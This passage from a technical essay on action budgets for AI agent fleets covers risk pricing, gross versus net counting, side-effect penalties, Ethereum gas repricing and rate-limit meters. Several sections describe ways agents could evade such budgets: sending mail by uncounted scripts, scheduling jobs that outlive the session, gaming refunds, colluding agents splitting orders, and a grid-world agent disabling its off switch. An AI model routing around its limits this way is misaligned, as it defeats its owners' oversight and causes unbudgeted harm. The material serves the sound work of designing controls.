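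This moves the problem to the people who write the specifications. If a developer marks a payment tool as refundable because the supplier usually agrees to refunds, every agent that uses the tool gets the wrong risk weight for its payments. Whoever approves the weights should therefore not be responsible for getting the agents' work done quickly. In the scheme by Cheng and colleagues, the organisation sets the value of its information, and a security officer adjusts the boundaries as conditions change.

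They also suggested letting users buy and sell units of risk, so that the units would go to the people with the best use for them. *Trading in Risk* (Molloy, Cheng and Rohatgi, 2008) develops the idea and proposes using markets to determine how much risk an organisation should tolerate. Such a market could allocate a limited allowance among agents, but someone independent of the buyers would still have to decide how many units each action uses.

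### When losses rise together

Even with correct labels and prices, a budget can underestimate losses if one event makes many of them worse at once. A supplier that normally refunds cancelled orders may stop paying when fifty agents cancel on the same day, or may go bankrupt. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler simulated a shared event that lowered the average recovery from 75 to 25 per cent. Losses then exceeded the tolerance in 59 per cent of runs, although the recorded total never passed the limit. At the lower recovery, an order loses 0.75v on average, while the account still charges 0.52v.

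Raising the charge for orders once the system detects the trigger works only if detection is almost immediate. With a five-step delay in a 50-step burst, losses still exceeded the tolerance in 39 per cent of runs, and a ten-step delay was no better than having no detector. The burst produces about 2.5 proposed orders per step, or about 25 in ten steps. At the median order size, these use 195,000 dollars of the 250,000-dollar budget. Ordinary orders have already used part of it, so little remains when the charge rises.

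Applying the burst charge all day would avoid the delay, but it would also block some ordinary orders, even on a day without a burst. Ordinary orders use about 85 per cent of the budget at the normal charge and would need about 123 per cent at 0.75v.

Value-at-risk can also understate total risk when a program adds it up across actions. Suppose a contract has a 4 per cent chance of losing 100,000 dollars and otherwise loses nothing. Its loss is zero in 96 per cent of cases, so its 95 per cent quantile, and therefore its charge, is zero. Two independent contracts of this kind have a 7.8 per cent chance (1 − 0.96²) of at least one loss, so the 95 per cent quantile of their combined loss is 100,000 dollars, but their charges still add up to zero. An agent could sign fifty such contracts without any charge to its budget, although the expected loss would be 200,000 dollars and the chance of at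 least one loss 87 per cent.

A measure of risk is subadditive if the risk of two actions together is never greater than the sum of their separate risks. A cumulative budget needs this property because the sum of the charges is meant to bound the total risk. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler acknowledge that value-at-risk lacks it and that expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases, has it. For one of the contracts above, the worst 5 per cent of cases consist of the 4 per cent with a loss of 100,000 dollars and another 1 per cent with no loss, so the expected shortfall is 80,000 dollars. For two contracts together it is about 103,000 dollars, which is less than the 160,000 dollars charged for the two separately.

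Switching to expected shortfall would still not have solved the problem of the shared trigger. With the fleet's normal recoveries, expected shortfall at the 95 per cent level is about 0.60v, below the average loss of 0.75v during the burst. Because expected shortfall is subadditive, the sum of the estimates for individual actions covers the combined risk even when losses are linked, but only if each estimate includes the bad days. A company whose records cover only normal trading would set the charge for each action too low under either measure.

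Subramanyam Sahoo's *The Controllability Trap* (2026), a governance framework for military AI agents, also proposes an "irreversibility budget". Mohammadi and Bindschaedler describe it as an additive cap that requires a person to authorise the agent again. They consider simple addition suitable when actions are few and people supervise them, but not for large fleets, where agents may split or mislabel actions and recoveries may fall together. Their own system also adds each new charge to a running total and compares the sum with a limit, but it uses a trusted source of prices and a single account shared by the whole fleet. They have not found a reliable way to raise the price of an order when other agents are taking the same risk, which they describe as the main open problem for a working system.

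## Counting actions or measuring the net change

Under the budgets described so far, an action can only add to the total. If an agent deletes a customer record by mistake and then restores it, a budget on write calls counts both actions, even though the database is back as it was. Under a budget that measures something else, restoring the record might leave the total unchanged or lower it.

### Five hundred deletions and 480 restorations

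Suppose an agent deletes 500 customer records, notices that its search was too broad and restores 480 of them. A gross count includes every action, which gives 980. A distinct count includes each item once, however often the agent alters it, which gives 500. A net measure is the difference between the present state and a reference state. If the reference is the database before the agent started, the net loss is 20 records.

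A count of distinct items depends on which items the program treats as the same. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), a test of agents that handle email, calendars and support tickets, collects unauthorised writes in a set, so two identical writes count once. But each entry includes the kind of action, so deleting a record and restoring it would add two entries.

Agents repeat actions often enough that it matters how a budget counts repeats. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) cites a study by Li in which leading agents repeated a write in 56 to 74 per cent of cases where the first write's result was still pending or the request had arrived twice. Setting a phone number to the same value twice does no harm, and a count of distinct changes correctly shows one. But if an agent pays an invoice twice, a count of distinct invoices also shows one, although the money has gone out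 twice.

Restoring a record doesn't undo everything that followed from deleting it. Suppose an agent deletes 500 customer records and then restores 480. If the company's system emails every customer whose account closes, 500 people have received a notice. If the repair took two hours, 480 customers also couldn't log in during that time. The net loss is still 20, because the measure compares only records.

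Effects of this kind are common in office work. *Task Success Is Not Enough* gave 201 tasks to each of 11 models, and 337 of the 2,211 runs included an unauthorised write. In half of those runs, at least one such write was visible outside the organisation, such as an email to a customer. The test measures whether the user had authorised a write, not how much harm it did.

### The case for a net measure

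A net measure tracks the outcome, which is usually what the owner cares about, and doesn't count cleanup against the agent. With a gross limit of 600 write calls, the agent in the example could delete 500 records but restore only 100 before the program stopped it, leaving the company missing 400 records instead of 20.

Automatic repair has the same problem. *POLAR* (2026) describes SagaLLM, an earlier system that prepares a compensating action for each step of a workflow and runs these actions in reverse order if the workflow fails. A workflow that fails after 60 writes may need 60 more to reverse them, and a gross limit of 100 would stop the repair after 40. The owner can avoid this by not counting restorations toward the limit, or go further and also subtract the original writes from the total as they are reversed.

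A net budget is stricter than it looks from the figure of 20, because the program checks the total before every action. After the 500th deletion the net loss is 500, so a limit of 100 would have blocked the 101st deletion. The net budget differs from the distinct one only once the agent starts restoring what it deleted, which frees up allowance under the net budget but not under the distinct one.

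### What a net total leaves out

A net total leaves out temporary harm. Under a limit of 100 missing records, an agent can delete 100, restore them and move on to the next 100. After five rounds, 500 customers have temporarily lost access, but the total has never passed 100. A company concerned about this can multiply the number of missing records by the time they were missing. In the original example, the two-hour gap comes to 960 customer-hours for the restored records alone.

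An agent can also offset a loss without repairing it. If the program compares only the number of records, adding 20 blank records cancels out the loss of 20 real ones. The program has to compare the records field by field.

A measure of net change can detect changes only in the parts of the state it covers. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) describes a test in which the built-in check covered the status field of a change request. Three models caused 20 damaging changes on the main task, and 18 of these altered only other fields, such as the description or the closing notes. The check recorded all 18 as successes, and only a comparison of the whole state revealed the damage. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge that Reads the World* (2026) makes a similar criticism of checks that monitor a single destination path. A gross count of write calls would at least have included those 18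 edits.

When several agents and people work on one system, it is unclear whose total should fall after a repair. Suppose one agent deletes the 500 records and a second agent restores 480. If the program subtracts 480 from the second agent's total, that total falls from zero to minus 480, and the agent could then delete 480 records beyond its normal limit. Subtracting from the first agent's total is safer because it only cancels deletions already counted, but it gives a careless agent its allowance back because of someone else's work. The owner may prefer to leave both totals unchanged and record the repair separately.

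### Refunds for undone actions

Ethereum, a public blockchain, has long given refunds of gas, the unit in which users pay for each transaction's computing and storage. Under the rules Johnson (2018) described in *EIP-1087*, filling an empty storage slot cost 20,000 gas and any other change cost 5,000. Johnson thought this excessive when one transaction changed the same slot several times. Tang (2019) set out a method of charging for the net change, using the slot's value at the start of the transaction, its current value and a refund counter.

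The difference between counting actions and measuring the net change can be large. According to one Ethereum Improvement Proposal, filling an empty storage slot and emptying it again within one transaction takes 212 gas with refunds and 20,112 without.

Ethereum also refunded users for clearing slots that had been in use before the transaction began, and this worked less well. Users filled slots with worthless data when gas was cheap and cleared them when it was expensive. According to *EIP3298*, an Ethereum Improvement Proposal to abolish refunds, the refunds also allowed usage to stay at twice the normal level for long periods. Another proposal removed some refunds and cut the maximum refund from half to a fifth of the gas a transaction used. A more recent draft would keep only the refund for a change undone within the same transaction, and *EIP-8358 Net Gas Metering for Account Changes*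 (rakita, 2026) proposes a similar rule for account balances.

The same restriction would suit an agent's budget. If an agent earned credit for deleting any file, it could create worthless files one day and delete them the next to increase its allowance. The agent should get a refund only when it returns the same object to its original value, and the refund should never exceed the charge for the original action.

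Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's design for a purchasing fleet includes refunds for orders that an agent cancels or successfully compensates, but their simulation leaves refunds out. They acknowledge that this makes the budget look more restrictive than it would be with refunds, and they list refund manipulation among the attacks to expect. A refund shouldn't exceed what the company recovered. If the system charged the account 7,800 dollars for an order and the supplier keeps a 500-dollar cancellation fee, the account should get back at most 7,300 dollars.

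### Choosing the reference state

A net measure needs a state to compare with. If that is the state at the start, the measure also counts changes the agent didn't make. Suppose the database held 10,000 records, and while the agent was deleting 20 of them, a scheduled clean-up removed 30 outdated ones. The database now holds 9,950 records, 50 fewer than at the start, so all 50 deletions count against the agent's budget even though it made only 20.

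The inaction state is the state that would exist now if the agent had never acted. Here it contains 9,970 records, which gives the correct loss of 20. The program can't observe this state, so it must reconstruct it from logs or a simulation. Reconstruction is easy for a scheduled clean-up but hard if a colleague would have acted differently without the agent.

The stepwise inaction state is the one that would exist if the agent had skipped only its latest step. Compared with that state, each deletion loses one record and each restoration gains one. For 500 deletions and 480 restorations, the total is 500 if the program counts only losses, 980 if it counts both losses and gains, and 20 if gains cancel losses. Unless gains cancel losses, a stepwise comparison therefore just counts actions.

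### Side-effect penalties in grid worlds

Researchers worked out these reference states for reinforcement learning agents, programs that learn by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as possible. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the reward at each step:

r − β × d

r is the task reward, d is the deviation from the reference state and β sets how much the deviation matters. Unlike a budget, the penalty never forbids an action, but it shows what an agent would do to keep such a measure low.

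Krakovna and colleagues tested this on grid worlds, boards on which an agent moves one square at a time. In one, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry person while the agent walks to a goal. When the starting state was the reference, agents using the two more refined measures described below took the sushi off the belt, because eaten sushi can't return to its starting state. The researchers call this interference. The equivalent in the database example would be an agent that blocks the clean-up to keep its own total down.

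In another grid world, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase keeps counting as a deviation from the inaction state. Under several of the penalties, the agent offset this deviation by putting the vase back on the belt to break after collecting the reward. With the stepwise reference, the agent did not offset under any of the penalties, because it was penalized only once for moving the vase.

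The deviation d also needs a definition. The simplest is whether the agent can still get back to the reference state, but this gives the same maximum value for breaking one vase or a hundred. Relative reachability instead covers all possible states. Let R(s; x) be the reachability of state x from state s, which is the probability that the agent can ever get there if it acts as well as possible. A discounted version gives a lower value to states that take longer to reach. For a current state s and a reference state s′,

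d = average over all x of max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0).

The measure d is the average loss of reachability. If there are four states, all certain to be reachable from the reference state, and the agent's action makes one permanently unreachable, d is 0.25. In a third grid world, where a box blocks the way to the goal, the agent pushed the box irreversibly into a corner under the simple measure but pushed it aside under relative reachability.

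In the customer database example, an agent that deletes 500 records has zero deviation under the undiscounted version as long as it can still restore them from a backup, even if it never does. Its deviation rises only when it destroys the last copy. The measure therefore suits irreversible harm, and a company that needs its records today would have to combine it with a count of missing records.

Attainable utility preservation, from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaces states with goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, each of which scores states or actions for some other purpose. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the highest total reward, with later rewards discounted, that the agent could collect under function i if it now takes action a in state s. With ∅ for doing nothing, the penalty is

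sum over i of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|,

which Turner and colleagues divide by a scaling term before they multiply it by a weight and subtract it from the reward. It includes gains as well as losses in ability, because an agent that disables its off switch becomes more able to pursue its goals. In a budget, the same reasoning would apply to an agent that gives itself new access rights.

Turner and colleagues compared variants in five grid worlds. The agent had to reach a goal, or in the vase world save the vase, without one particular side effect:

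| Penalty | Wedges a crate in a corner | Bumps into a person | Disables the off switch | Saves a vase, then breaks it | Stops a pallet on its way to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Attainable utility, starting state | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Attainable utility, inaction state | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Attainable utility, stepwise | No | No | No | No | No |
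| Attainable utility, stepwise, losses only | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Relative reachability, inaction state, losses only | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |

Five random auxiliary functions were enough for good results in the crate world. Turner and colleagues expected that relative reachability would also pass all five tests if it used a stepwise reference state and penalized gains, so the table is better evidence about reference states than about the two measures.

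All the agents in the table except the one without a penalty had a perfect model of their board. In their own tests, Krakovna and colleagues set β separately for each board, choosing the value that performed best on a score hidden from the agent. Designers of real systems have no such score, so the results show how well each penalty can work, but not how well it would work with a setting chosen in advance.

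A stepwise comparison can also miss delayed damage. Just after an agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact, so the comparison shows no damage. Scheduling a deletion for midnight raises the same problem. Both groups therefore simulate what happens next, with and without the step. Doing nothing can also be a poor baseline. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, letting go of the wheel on a winding road leads to a crash, so an agent that spills coffee while driving gets no penalty, because the spill is compared with the crash.

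### Applications to language-model agents

The exact calculation of relative reachability compares all pairs of states, which Krakovna and colleagues consider infeasible beyond grid worlds. An email system has far too many states, and nobody has a perfect simulator of what its users would do next. Work on language-model agents has kept the reference but replaced the calculation. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) replaces the Q-values with scores from several weaker models and penalises an action by how far its scores differ from those of a cautious default.

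*Insuring Every Action* (2026) describes a budget that prices each action against a fixed safe default and lets the action run only if its price fits the remaining reserve. The default need not be inaction. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) discusses a proposal by Kosoy whose baseline is an agent that always hands the decision to a person. For an agent that pays invoices, this is more realistic than a baseline in which no invoices are paid.

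Another option is to compare the agent's changes with those of a correct run. *AgentSkiller* (2026), a method for generating training data, does this by computing how each run changed the initial state. If an agent is told to delete 20 particular records, a budget for mistakes could exclude those deletions and count only differences from the correct run. This requires knowing the correct result beforehand, which is normal in a test but rare in everyday work.

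### Measuring the change before it happens

A net budget can stop a loss only if the program can measure a change before making it permanent. Many tools offer a dry run, which reports what a command would do without doing it. Terraform, a tool that builds cloud systems from a written description, prints a plan of the resources it would add, change and destroy. If a plan would destroy three databases and the budget allows one, the program can refuse to carry it out.

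Databases allow a more exact method through transactions, which are groups of changes that take effect completely or not at all. The program can start a transaction, run the deletion, read the number of affected rows and cancel the transaction if that number exceeds the remaining budget. The count comes from the deletion itself, so it can't go out of date between the check and the action.

The row count a database reports normally covers only the table named in the command, so deleting one customer may report one row even though the database also deletes that customer's 40 orders from another table. Databases also differ in whether they count a row when an update sets a field to the value it already has. PostgreSQL counts it, but MySQL by default does not. For these updates, the same row limit is therefore gross in PostgreSQL and net in MySQL.

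If no dry run exists, the program can make the change in a copy. *Planarian* (2026) saves the state of an agent's environment so that the agent can try alternatives and return to an earlier state. Comparing the saved state with the result would show how much to charge against the budget. This does not work for an email or a bank transfer, because its effects occur outside the copy, but a preview can still show the recipients and the amount.

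A preview of a planned write is less reliable if the model itself has to act on it. On 115 of the tasks in *Task Success Is Not Enough*, a structured preview significantly reduced unauthorised writes for only one of three models. A policy of asking for confirmation reduced them by 52 to 71 per cent in all three, but the share of tasks completed fell by 13 to 17 percentage points. In both cases, the prompt told the model what to do, whereas a program that reads the row count and cancels the transaction doesn't depend on the model's judgement.

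### Gross and net limits in trading

Trading firms limit both net and gross positions, because each measure is misleading alone. A long position gains when a price rises, and a short position gains when it falls. The net position is long minus short, and the gross position is long plus short. A trader with $60 million of long positions and $50 million of short ones has a net position of $10 million and a gross position of $110 million.

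If both sides are in the same contract, at the same clearing house and with the same delivery date, they cancel and the net figure is right. If the trader is long in one oil company and short in another, their share prices can move apart, and the gross limit covers this risk. A 10 per cent fall in the first and a 10 per cent rise in the second would cost 11 million dollars, more than the whole net position.

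Neither limit restricts the number of trades. A trader who buys and then sells 1,000 shares 20 times in a day ends with a position of zero, but has traded 40,000 shares and paid fees on all of them. Similarly, an agent that places and cancels orders all day may end with no open orders, even though its suppliers have processed every order it placed.

### Which harms suit which measure

The choice depends on whether a later action can take the harm back:

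| Harm | Suitable measure | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Model costs, notices sent, payments the company can't recover | Gross | Later actions don't cancel them |
| Customers whose data the agent read or whose service it interrupted | Distinct | A second look at the same person's data usually adds little |
| Missing records, open orders, servers left running | Net, compared with inaction | The harm ends when someone repairs the change |
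| Periods without access | Number affected × time | A later repair doesn't give the time back |
| Access rights granted | Gross, plus net including gains | Someone may use a right before the agent withdraws it |

One activity can need several of these. For the customer database, a limit of 100 missing records would have stopped the faulty deletion after 100 customers and still let the agent restore them. A separate limit of 200 distinct customers a day would have stopped it from working through the other 400 in batches. Neither limit would have recalled the first 100 notices, so the owner might also delay notices by an hour to give the agent time to correct a mistake.

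## What goes uncounted, and how behaviour shifts towards it

Limits on missing records and on affected customers would both have caught the faulty deletion, but neither counts the emails the agent sends or the model time it uses. Every budget leaves something out, and once a budget limits behaviour, effort shifts to whatever it doesn't count. This is a narrower form of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down once a government uses them for control.

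### A job with one measured task

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained the mechanism in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). In the simplest version of their model, a worker spends t₁ hours on a task the employer can measure and t₂ hours on one it can't. The strain depends only on the total, t₁ + t₂, and the worker will willingly work some hours, say six a day, without extra pay.

- Under a fixed wage, the worker does six hours and has no reason to prefer either task, so the employer can ask for any split.
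- If the employer pays a bonus for each measured hour, an hour of either task is equally tiring but only one of them pays. The worker puts every hour into the measured task, however small the bonus.
- If the job is worthless without the unmeasured task, the employer does best to pay no bonus at all.

A budget discourages the counted activity, whereas the bonus rewarded it, but both lead to substitution between counted and uncounted activity. Suppose an agent has to notify 500 customers, its email tool allows 100 messages a day, and it can also write a script that sends mail directly. If it simply tries to finish the job, it sends 100 messages with the tool and 400 by script, and the budget counts only 100. Using the tool carries no penalty below the limit, so an agent switches to uncounted methods only when it reaches the limit or plans ahead for it.

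Paying no bonus corresponds to setting no limit, which would leave the total unbounded. Holmström and Milgrom also discuss employers who forbid some activities outright, such as private business during working hours. This approach applies better to agents, since the owner can remove the agent's ability to send mail from a script.

### Optimisation, accident and attack

The same 400 messages can have three different causes. An agent may optimise around the limit, for example because its training rewarded finished tasks and penalised only counted calls. An ordinary agent may reach the route that uses less of the budget by chance, when the email tool returns an error and it tries another tool, as it would after any error. Or an attacker may have looked for the action that does the most harm per unit of budget and planted an instruction to take it.

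Each cause needs a different response. A clear refusal ("the daily limit applies to all email, so stop here") may be enough for the ordinary agent. The optimising agent needs different training, or a count that includes the script. Neither wording nor training is a dependable defence against an attacker, who only has to find one route the program doesn't block.

Recent experiments suggest that many agents take little notice of a limit until they reach it. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro made an average of 13.77 searches with a budget of 30 calls and 14.24 with a budget of 100, and its accuracy barely changed. On average, it stayed well within the smaller budget and didn't need to economise, but it also didn't use the larger one to search more deeply. In *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), five leading agents predicted at each step how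 much more budget they would need. Agents that were better at the tasks were not reliably better at the predictions (the correlation was about 0.35).

These experiments measure how well agents adapt to a limit and don't test whether they evade one. The results suggest that, at least for the models tested, agents are less likely to plan elaborately around a distant limit than to get around one by accident after a refusal. Training agents to manage their budgets could change this, since an agent that tracks how much each action counts against its budget also has the information to find actions that don't count.

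### Large calls and small calls

A budget that counts each call equally favours large calls, such as a single message to a mailing list of 10,000 people, while a cap on the size of each call favours small ones.

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler also ran the splitting attack on their purchasing fleet without the shared budget. Each of the colluding agents' orders was below the 50,000-dollar cap, so the per-order caps and rate limits let through all 1.5 million dollars, compared with 459,000 dollars under the shared budget. The fleet's losses rose from 2.4 to 3.9 times the company's tolerance, the increase one would expect from losing a quarter of the 1.5 million dollars.

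The budget limited the theft but left the rest of the fleet almost nothing for honest purchases. The attackers' orders, counted at 52 per cent of their value, used about 239,000 of the 250,000 dollars in the account. When Mohammadi and Bindschaedler also capped each agent at 5 per cent of the budget, the attackers moved only 200,000 dollars.

### Work outside the meter

A budget that counts calls to metered tools misses work done by other means. A general-purpose tool such as a command line can do what a dozen metered tools do, including sending mail. A script can also schedule a job that runs after the session has closed, when the session's budget no longer exists. To include this work, the budget would have to count at the mail server or the network connection, because all the routes pass through there.

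Hidden reasoning tokens can push usage far above a program's cap. If the program caps an answer at 1,000 tokens and the model first uses 8,000 hidden ones, the provider bills for 9,000. For reasoning models, Khan therefore relies first on the provider's settings for how much a model may reason, and treats a budget in the caller's own program as a second layer. Counts can also be incomplete because a provider may omit the final usage figures when the caller cancels an answer midway.

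Research budgets have similar gaps. *Spend Less, Reason Better* (2026), a method for planning an agent's searches, counts each successful tool call as one unit and counts only output tokens. It does not count failed calls or the history that the model rereads at every step. This is reasonable for comparing search methods, but a company that copied the rule would count nothing for a tool that fails in a loop.

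An agent can also use computers that its owner doesn't pay for. It might send a long document to a supplier's chatbot for a summary, or run its tests on a free public service. The owner's bill falls while the total amount of computing stays the same or grows. The owner may not mind this, but the supplier will if a thousand agents do it.

### The reviewer's attention

When a limit sends excess actions to a person for approval, reviewing them takes time that a budget in dollars or calls doesn't count. If an agent sends 300 requests in an afternoon and each takes a minute to review, a careful reviewer needs five hours. A reviewer who approves them without reading them finishes sooner and leaves the same record.

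Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, studied a related burden, the questions that agents put to customers. They ran eight models on 382 customer-service tasks with simulated users. Each question used one unit of attention, plus up to one more if it was hard to read and up to one more if another model judged it not worth asking. Limits of one, two and three questions per task cut the attention used by 73, 52 and 36 per cent. The average task score fell from 49.4 out of 100 by 7.1, 4.0 and 2.8 points. These falls understate the loss, because agents earned much of the score without asking anything. The limits preserved 49, 71 and 80 per cent of the points that questions added. Telling the agents to ask sparingly, without a limit, cut the attention used by only 16 per cent.

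The question limit counts a message that bundles five questions as one, and it excludes messages that company rules require, such as identity checks. Questions also differ in how much they tire people. Zhang and colleagues gave two annotators 60 pairs of conversations with equal numbers of questions. Excluding ties, the annotators judged the conversation with the higher attention cost more tiring 75 per cent of the time. They read transcripts and didn't answer the questions themselves, so this is only indirect evidence about fatigue.

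Saving attention can also use more of another resource. An extra step that checked each proposed question against a memory of earlier answers reduced attention use by a further 13 per cent but added about 15,000 tokens per session.

### How Ethereum priced its operations

Attackers have looked for gaps in Ethereum's budget, which is measured in gas. Every node, a computer that checks the blockchain, repeats every operation in every transaction. Each operation uses gas, a combined unit that weights computing, storage and disk access, and each block of transactions has a gas limit. *Broken Metre* (Perez and Livshits, 2020) gives the example of a program that multiplies 2 by 3 and stores the result. The program uses 20,014 gas, of which storage accounts for 20,000.

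One badly underpriced operation was EXTCODESIZE, which looks up the length of another program's code. It cost 20 gas, although the node often had to read from disk to run it. On 22 September 2016, attackers began flooding the network with transactions that called it repeatedly. Buterin (2016) reported in *Transaction spam attack* that a block could require about 50,000 disk reads and take 20 to 60 seconds to check, and that the network produced blocks two to three times more slowly. The 50,000 lookups used about a million gas, less than a quarter of the block limit at the time.

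Buterin's emergency advice was to enlarge the nodes' caches and cut the gas limit by about two thirds. The lower limit reduced the damage but also cut capacity for everyone else, because changing the limit can't correct one wrong weight.

Another attack used SUICIDE, an operation that closed a program and sent its remaining money to a chosen address. If the address didn't exist, Ethereum created it at no charge. The attackers created about 19 million accounts this way (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2017, *An Adaptive Gas Cost Mechanism for Ethereum*). They paid very little, but every node had to store the accounts and every new node had to process the transactions that created them.

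On 13 October, Swende (2016), in *Announcement of imminent hard fork for EIP150 gas cost changes*, advised miners to lower the limit further, to 500,000 gas, until new prices took effect. A second upgrade would then remove the empty accounts. Buterin (2016), in *EIP-150*, derived the new charges from a physical target, that no block should require nodes to read more than about 8 megabytes. SUICIDE now cost 5,000 gas, plus 25,000 if it created an account. Four years later, Buterin and Swende (2020), in *EIP-2929*, concluded that the increases had been too small and proposed to raise the charges for reading stored data again:

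| Operation | Gas before the 2016 revision | Gas after it | Gas under *EIP-2929*, first use in a transaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up code size (EXTCODESIZE) | 20 | 700 | 2,600 |
| Look up a balance (BALANCE) | 20 | 400 | 2,600 |
| Read a stored value (SLOAD) | 50 | 200 | 2,100 |
| Call another program (CALL) | 40 | 700 | 2,600 |

Under *EIP-2929*, a repeated read of the same item costs only 100 gas, because the node already has it in memory.

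### Prices that go out of date

Chen and colleagues timed individual operations after the 2016 revision and found that two kinds of division had the same charge although one took more than four times as long. They argued that fixed charges may always leave some operation underpriced, because the factors that determine its resource use keep changing. For example, Swende (2019) noted in *EIP-1884* that growth in Ethereum's stored data had made some operations more demanding than when developers set their charges. Chen and colleagues proposed a charge that rises when an operation runs far more often than usual. In tests on a private blockchain, this stopped known attacks at negligible extra cost to ordinary users.

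Perez and Livshits compared gas with actual resource use before and after the 2016 revision. The correlation with storage rose from 0.775 to 0.907, but the correlation with processor time barely changed, from 0.528 to 0.507. The revision had mainly corrected the gas charged for the resource that the attackers exploited. Perez and Livshits then used a search program to write deliberately slow contracts (Ethereum programs). These ran on average more than 100 times slower than typical contracts, and one block of about 9.9 million gas took about 93 seconds to process. The Ethereum Foundation paid them a $5,000 reward for reporting the weakness.

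Better weights can't fix every problem with a single unit, because computing can't replace storage or bandwidth. Diamandis, Evans and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Pricing for Non-fungible Resources*, object that a single unit fixes the relative prices of such resources in advance, and they show how to price each one separately as demand changes. Since 2024, Ethereum has counted blobs, a kind of data, separately from gas. *Does Your Blockchain Need Multidimensional Transaction Fees?* (2025) favours keeping one unit where that wastes little capacity.

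Ethereum's next upgrade, Glamsterdam, counts the creation of new stored data separately from other gas but keeps one fee, which follows whichever count is closer to congestion. Wu, Leonardos and colleagues (2026), in *More Meters or More Prices?*, simulated this design and one with a separate fee for each resource. Under the single fee, storage reached its target first and pushed up the price of everything else, so computing capacity went unused. Separate fees allowed 4 to 34 per cent more computation. Computation was still restricted because it also produces data that nodes must send to each other, and that data reached its own limit. The simulation assumes that demand for each resource depends only on its own price, which past data can't confirm because Ethereum had never changed the prices independently.

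Correcting prices late is disruptive because people build on the old ones. The Ethereum Foundation's *Glamsterdam Repricing Impact for Smart Contract Developers* (2026) replayed past transactions under the new charges. Most gave the same result, and some needed only a higher gas limit, but a few contracts failed even with a higher limit. CryptoPotato's *Ethereum's Much-Awaited Glamsterdam Upgrade Finally Gets a December Test Date* reports that one Foundation developer estimated about 15,000 contracts could be affected, and that developers cancelled a test planned for October after a security firm raised concerns. The Block's *Ethereum devs schedule Glamsterdam upgrade for Hoodi testnet on Dec. 15* (2026) reports that developers agreed in late November 2026 to keep the new charges and scheduled the next public test for 15 December.

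### Remedies and their costs

An agent's owner has a harder problem than Ethereum's developers because the owner has no complete list of operations. Using several units at once narrows the gaps. A limit on recipients stops the bulk message that a call limit lets through, and a token limit stops a long loop of cheap calls. But each new unit adds interruptions, needs its own measurements, and needs someone to keep its charges up to date. It also helps only if the agent's main routes pass through the meter, because five limits inside the email tool don't cover anything that a script sends.

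Charging unidentified actions at the highest rate that could apply can stop legitimate work. Suppose an agent has 100 points a day, an email uses 1 point and an unrecognised command uses 20. Five unrecognised commands then use up the day's budget, which is tolerable for an agent that pays invoices but useless for one that writes software and runs hundreds of commands. The owner can lower the default charge by restricting what a command can reach. In a sealed environment with no network connection and only copies of files, a script can't send mail or destroy an original, so a low charge is safe. Someone then has to build that environment and approve each exception.

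Audits can find routes that nobody thought to count. The auditor compares the budget's total with a record that the agent's tools didn't produce, such as the provider's invoice, the mail server's log or the database's record of changes. If the budget shows 100 emails and the server shows 500, the agent has another way to send email. Tokens need the same check when, as in Khan, the budget relies on the provider's usage figures, because reported usage can stay within the limit while the bill is higher.

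An audit comes too late to stop the loss it discovers. In the purchasing simulation, a switch was set to halt the fleet once observed losses reached the tolerance. When its information was 50 steps old, losses grew to 2.2 times the tolerance. Audits are therefore better for correcting charges than for enforcing limits, and they need a regular schedule. Ethereum's developers replayed old transactions before changing their prices. An agent's owner can similarly run last month's logs through a proposed table of charges to see which honest tasks it would have stopped.

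## Fixed windows, rolling windows and buckets: how the meters work

Programs can compute S, the running total in the rule S + c ≤ L, in several ways, and the choice affects how much an agent can do. Suppose the limit is 100 requests an hour, and an agent that has sent no requests all morning sends 100 at 10:59 and another 100 at 11:01. Depending on the meter, the program admits between 100 and 200 of these 200 requests.

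Most of the methods come from telecommunications. Around 1990, engineers planning networks to carry phone calls, video and data in small packets needed to check that each customer kept to an agreed rate. Berger, Eckberg and colleagues (1990) described the checks then under discussion and considered how a contract between network and user should specify the traffic.

### Fixed windows

A fixed-window counter stores the start time of each account's current window and the sum of the charges since then. When a request arrives after the window has ended, the program starts a new window and sets the sum to zero. If the sum plus the request's charge is no more than the limit, the program admits the request and adds the charge to the sum.

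With windows that start on the hour, the 100 requests at 10:59 fill the window from 10:00 to 11:00. The count returns to zero at 11:00, and the program admits the other 100 at 11:01. The agent has made 200 requests in two minutes without exceeding the limit in either window. This boundary effect can at most double the limit over a short period, because an interval no longer than one window touches at most two of them. An interval of length t touches at most ⌈t/W⌉ + 1 windows of length W, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up, so the number of requests in it is at most

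L × (⌈t/W⌉ + 1).

Over 24 hours that comes to 2,500 rather than 2,400. So the boundary matters when a short burst causes the damage, as with the fifty purchasing agents and the price alert, but under an hourly limit it adds little to a month's bill.

An owner who can't accept more than 100 requests in any hour could lower the limit to 50 per clock hour, but an agent that works steadily would then get only half as much done. Fixed windows can also make agents act at the same moment. If fifty agents are waiting for a shared daily budget to reset, they all resume at midnight.

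Network engineers call this meter the jumping window. Castelli, Forcina and Tonietti (1992) modelled a customer who sends packets at a constant rate, but some packets bunch up behind other traffic before they reach the network. They set a jumping window and a leaky bucket (described below) to allow for this bunching, and found that the leaky bucket gave tighter control.

### The sliding log

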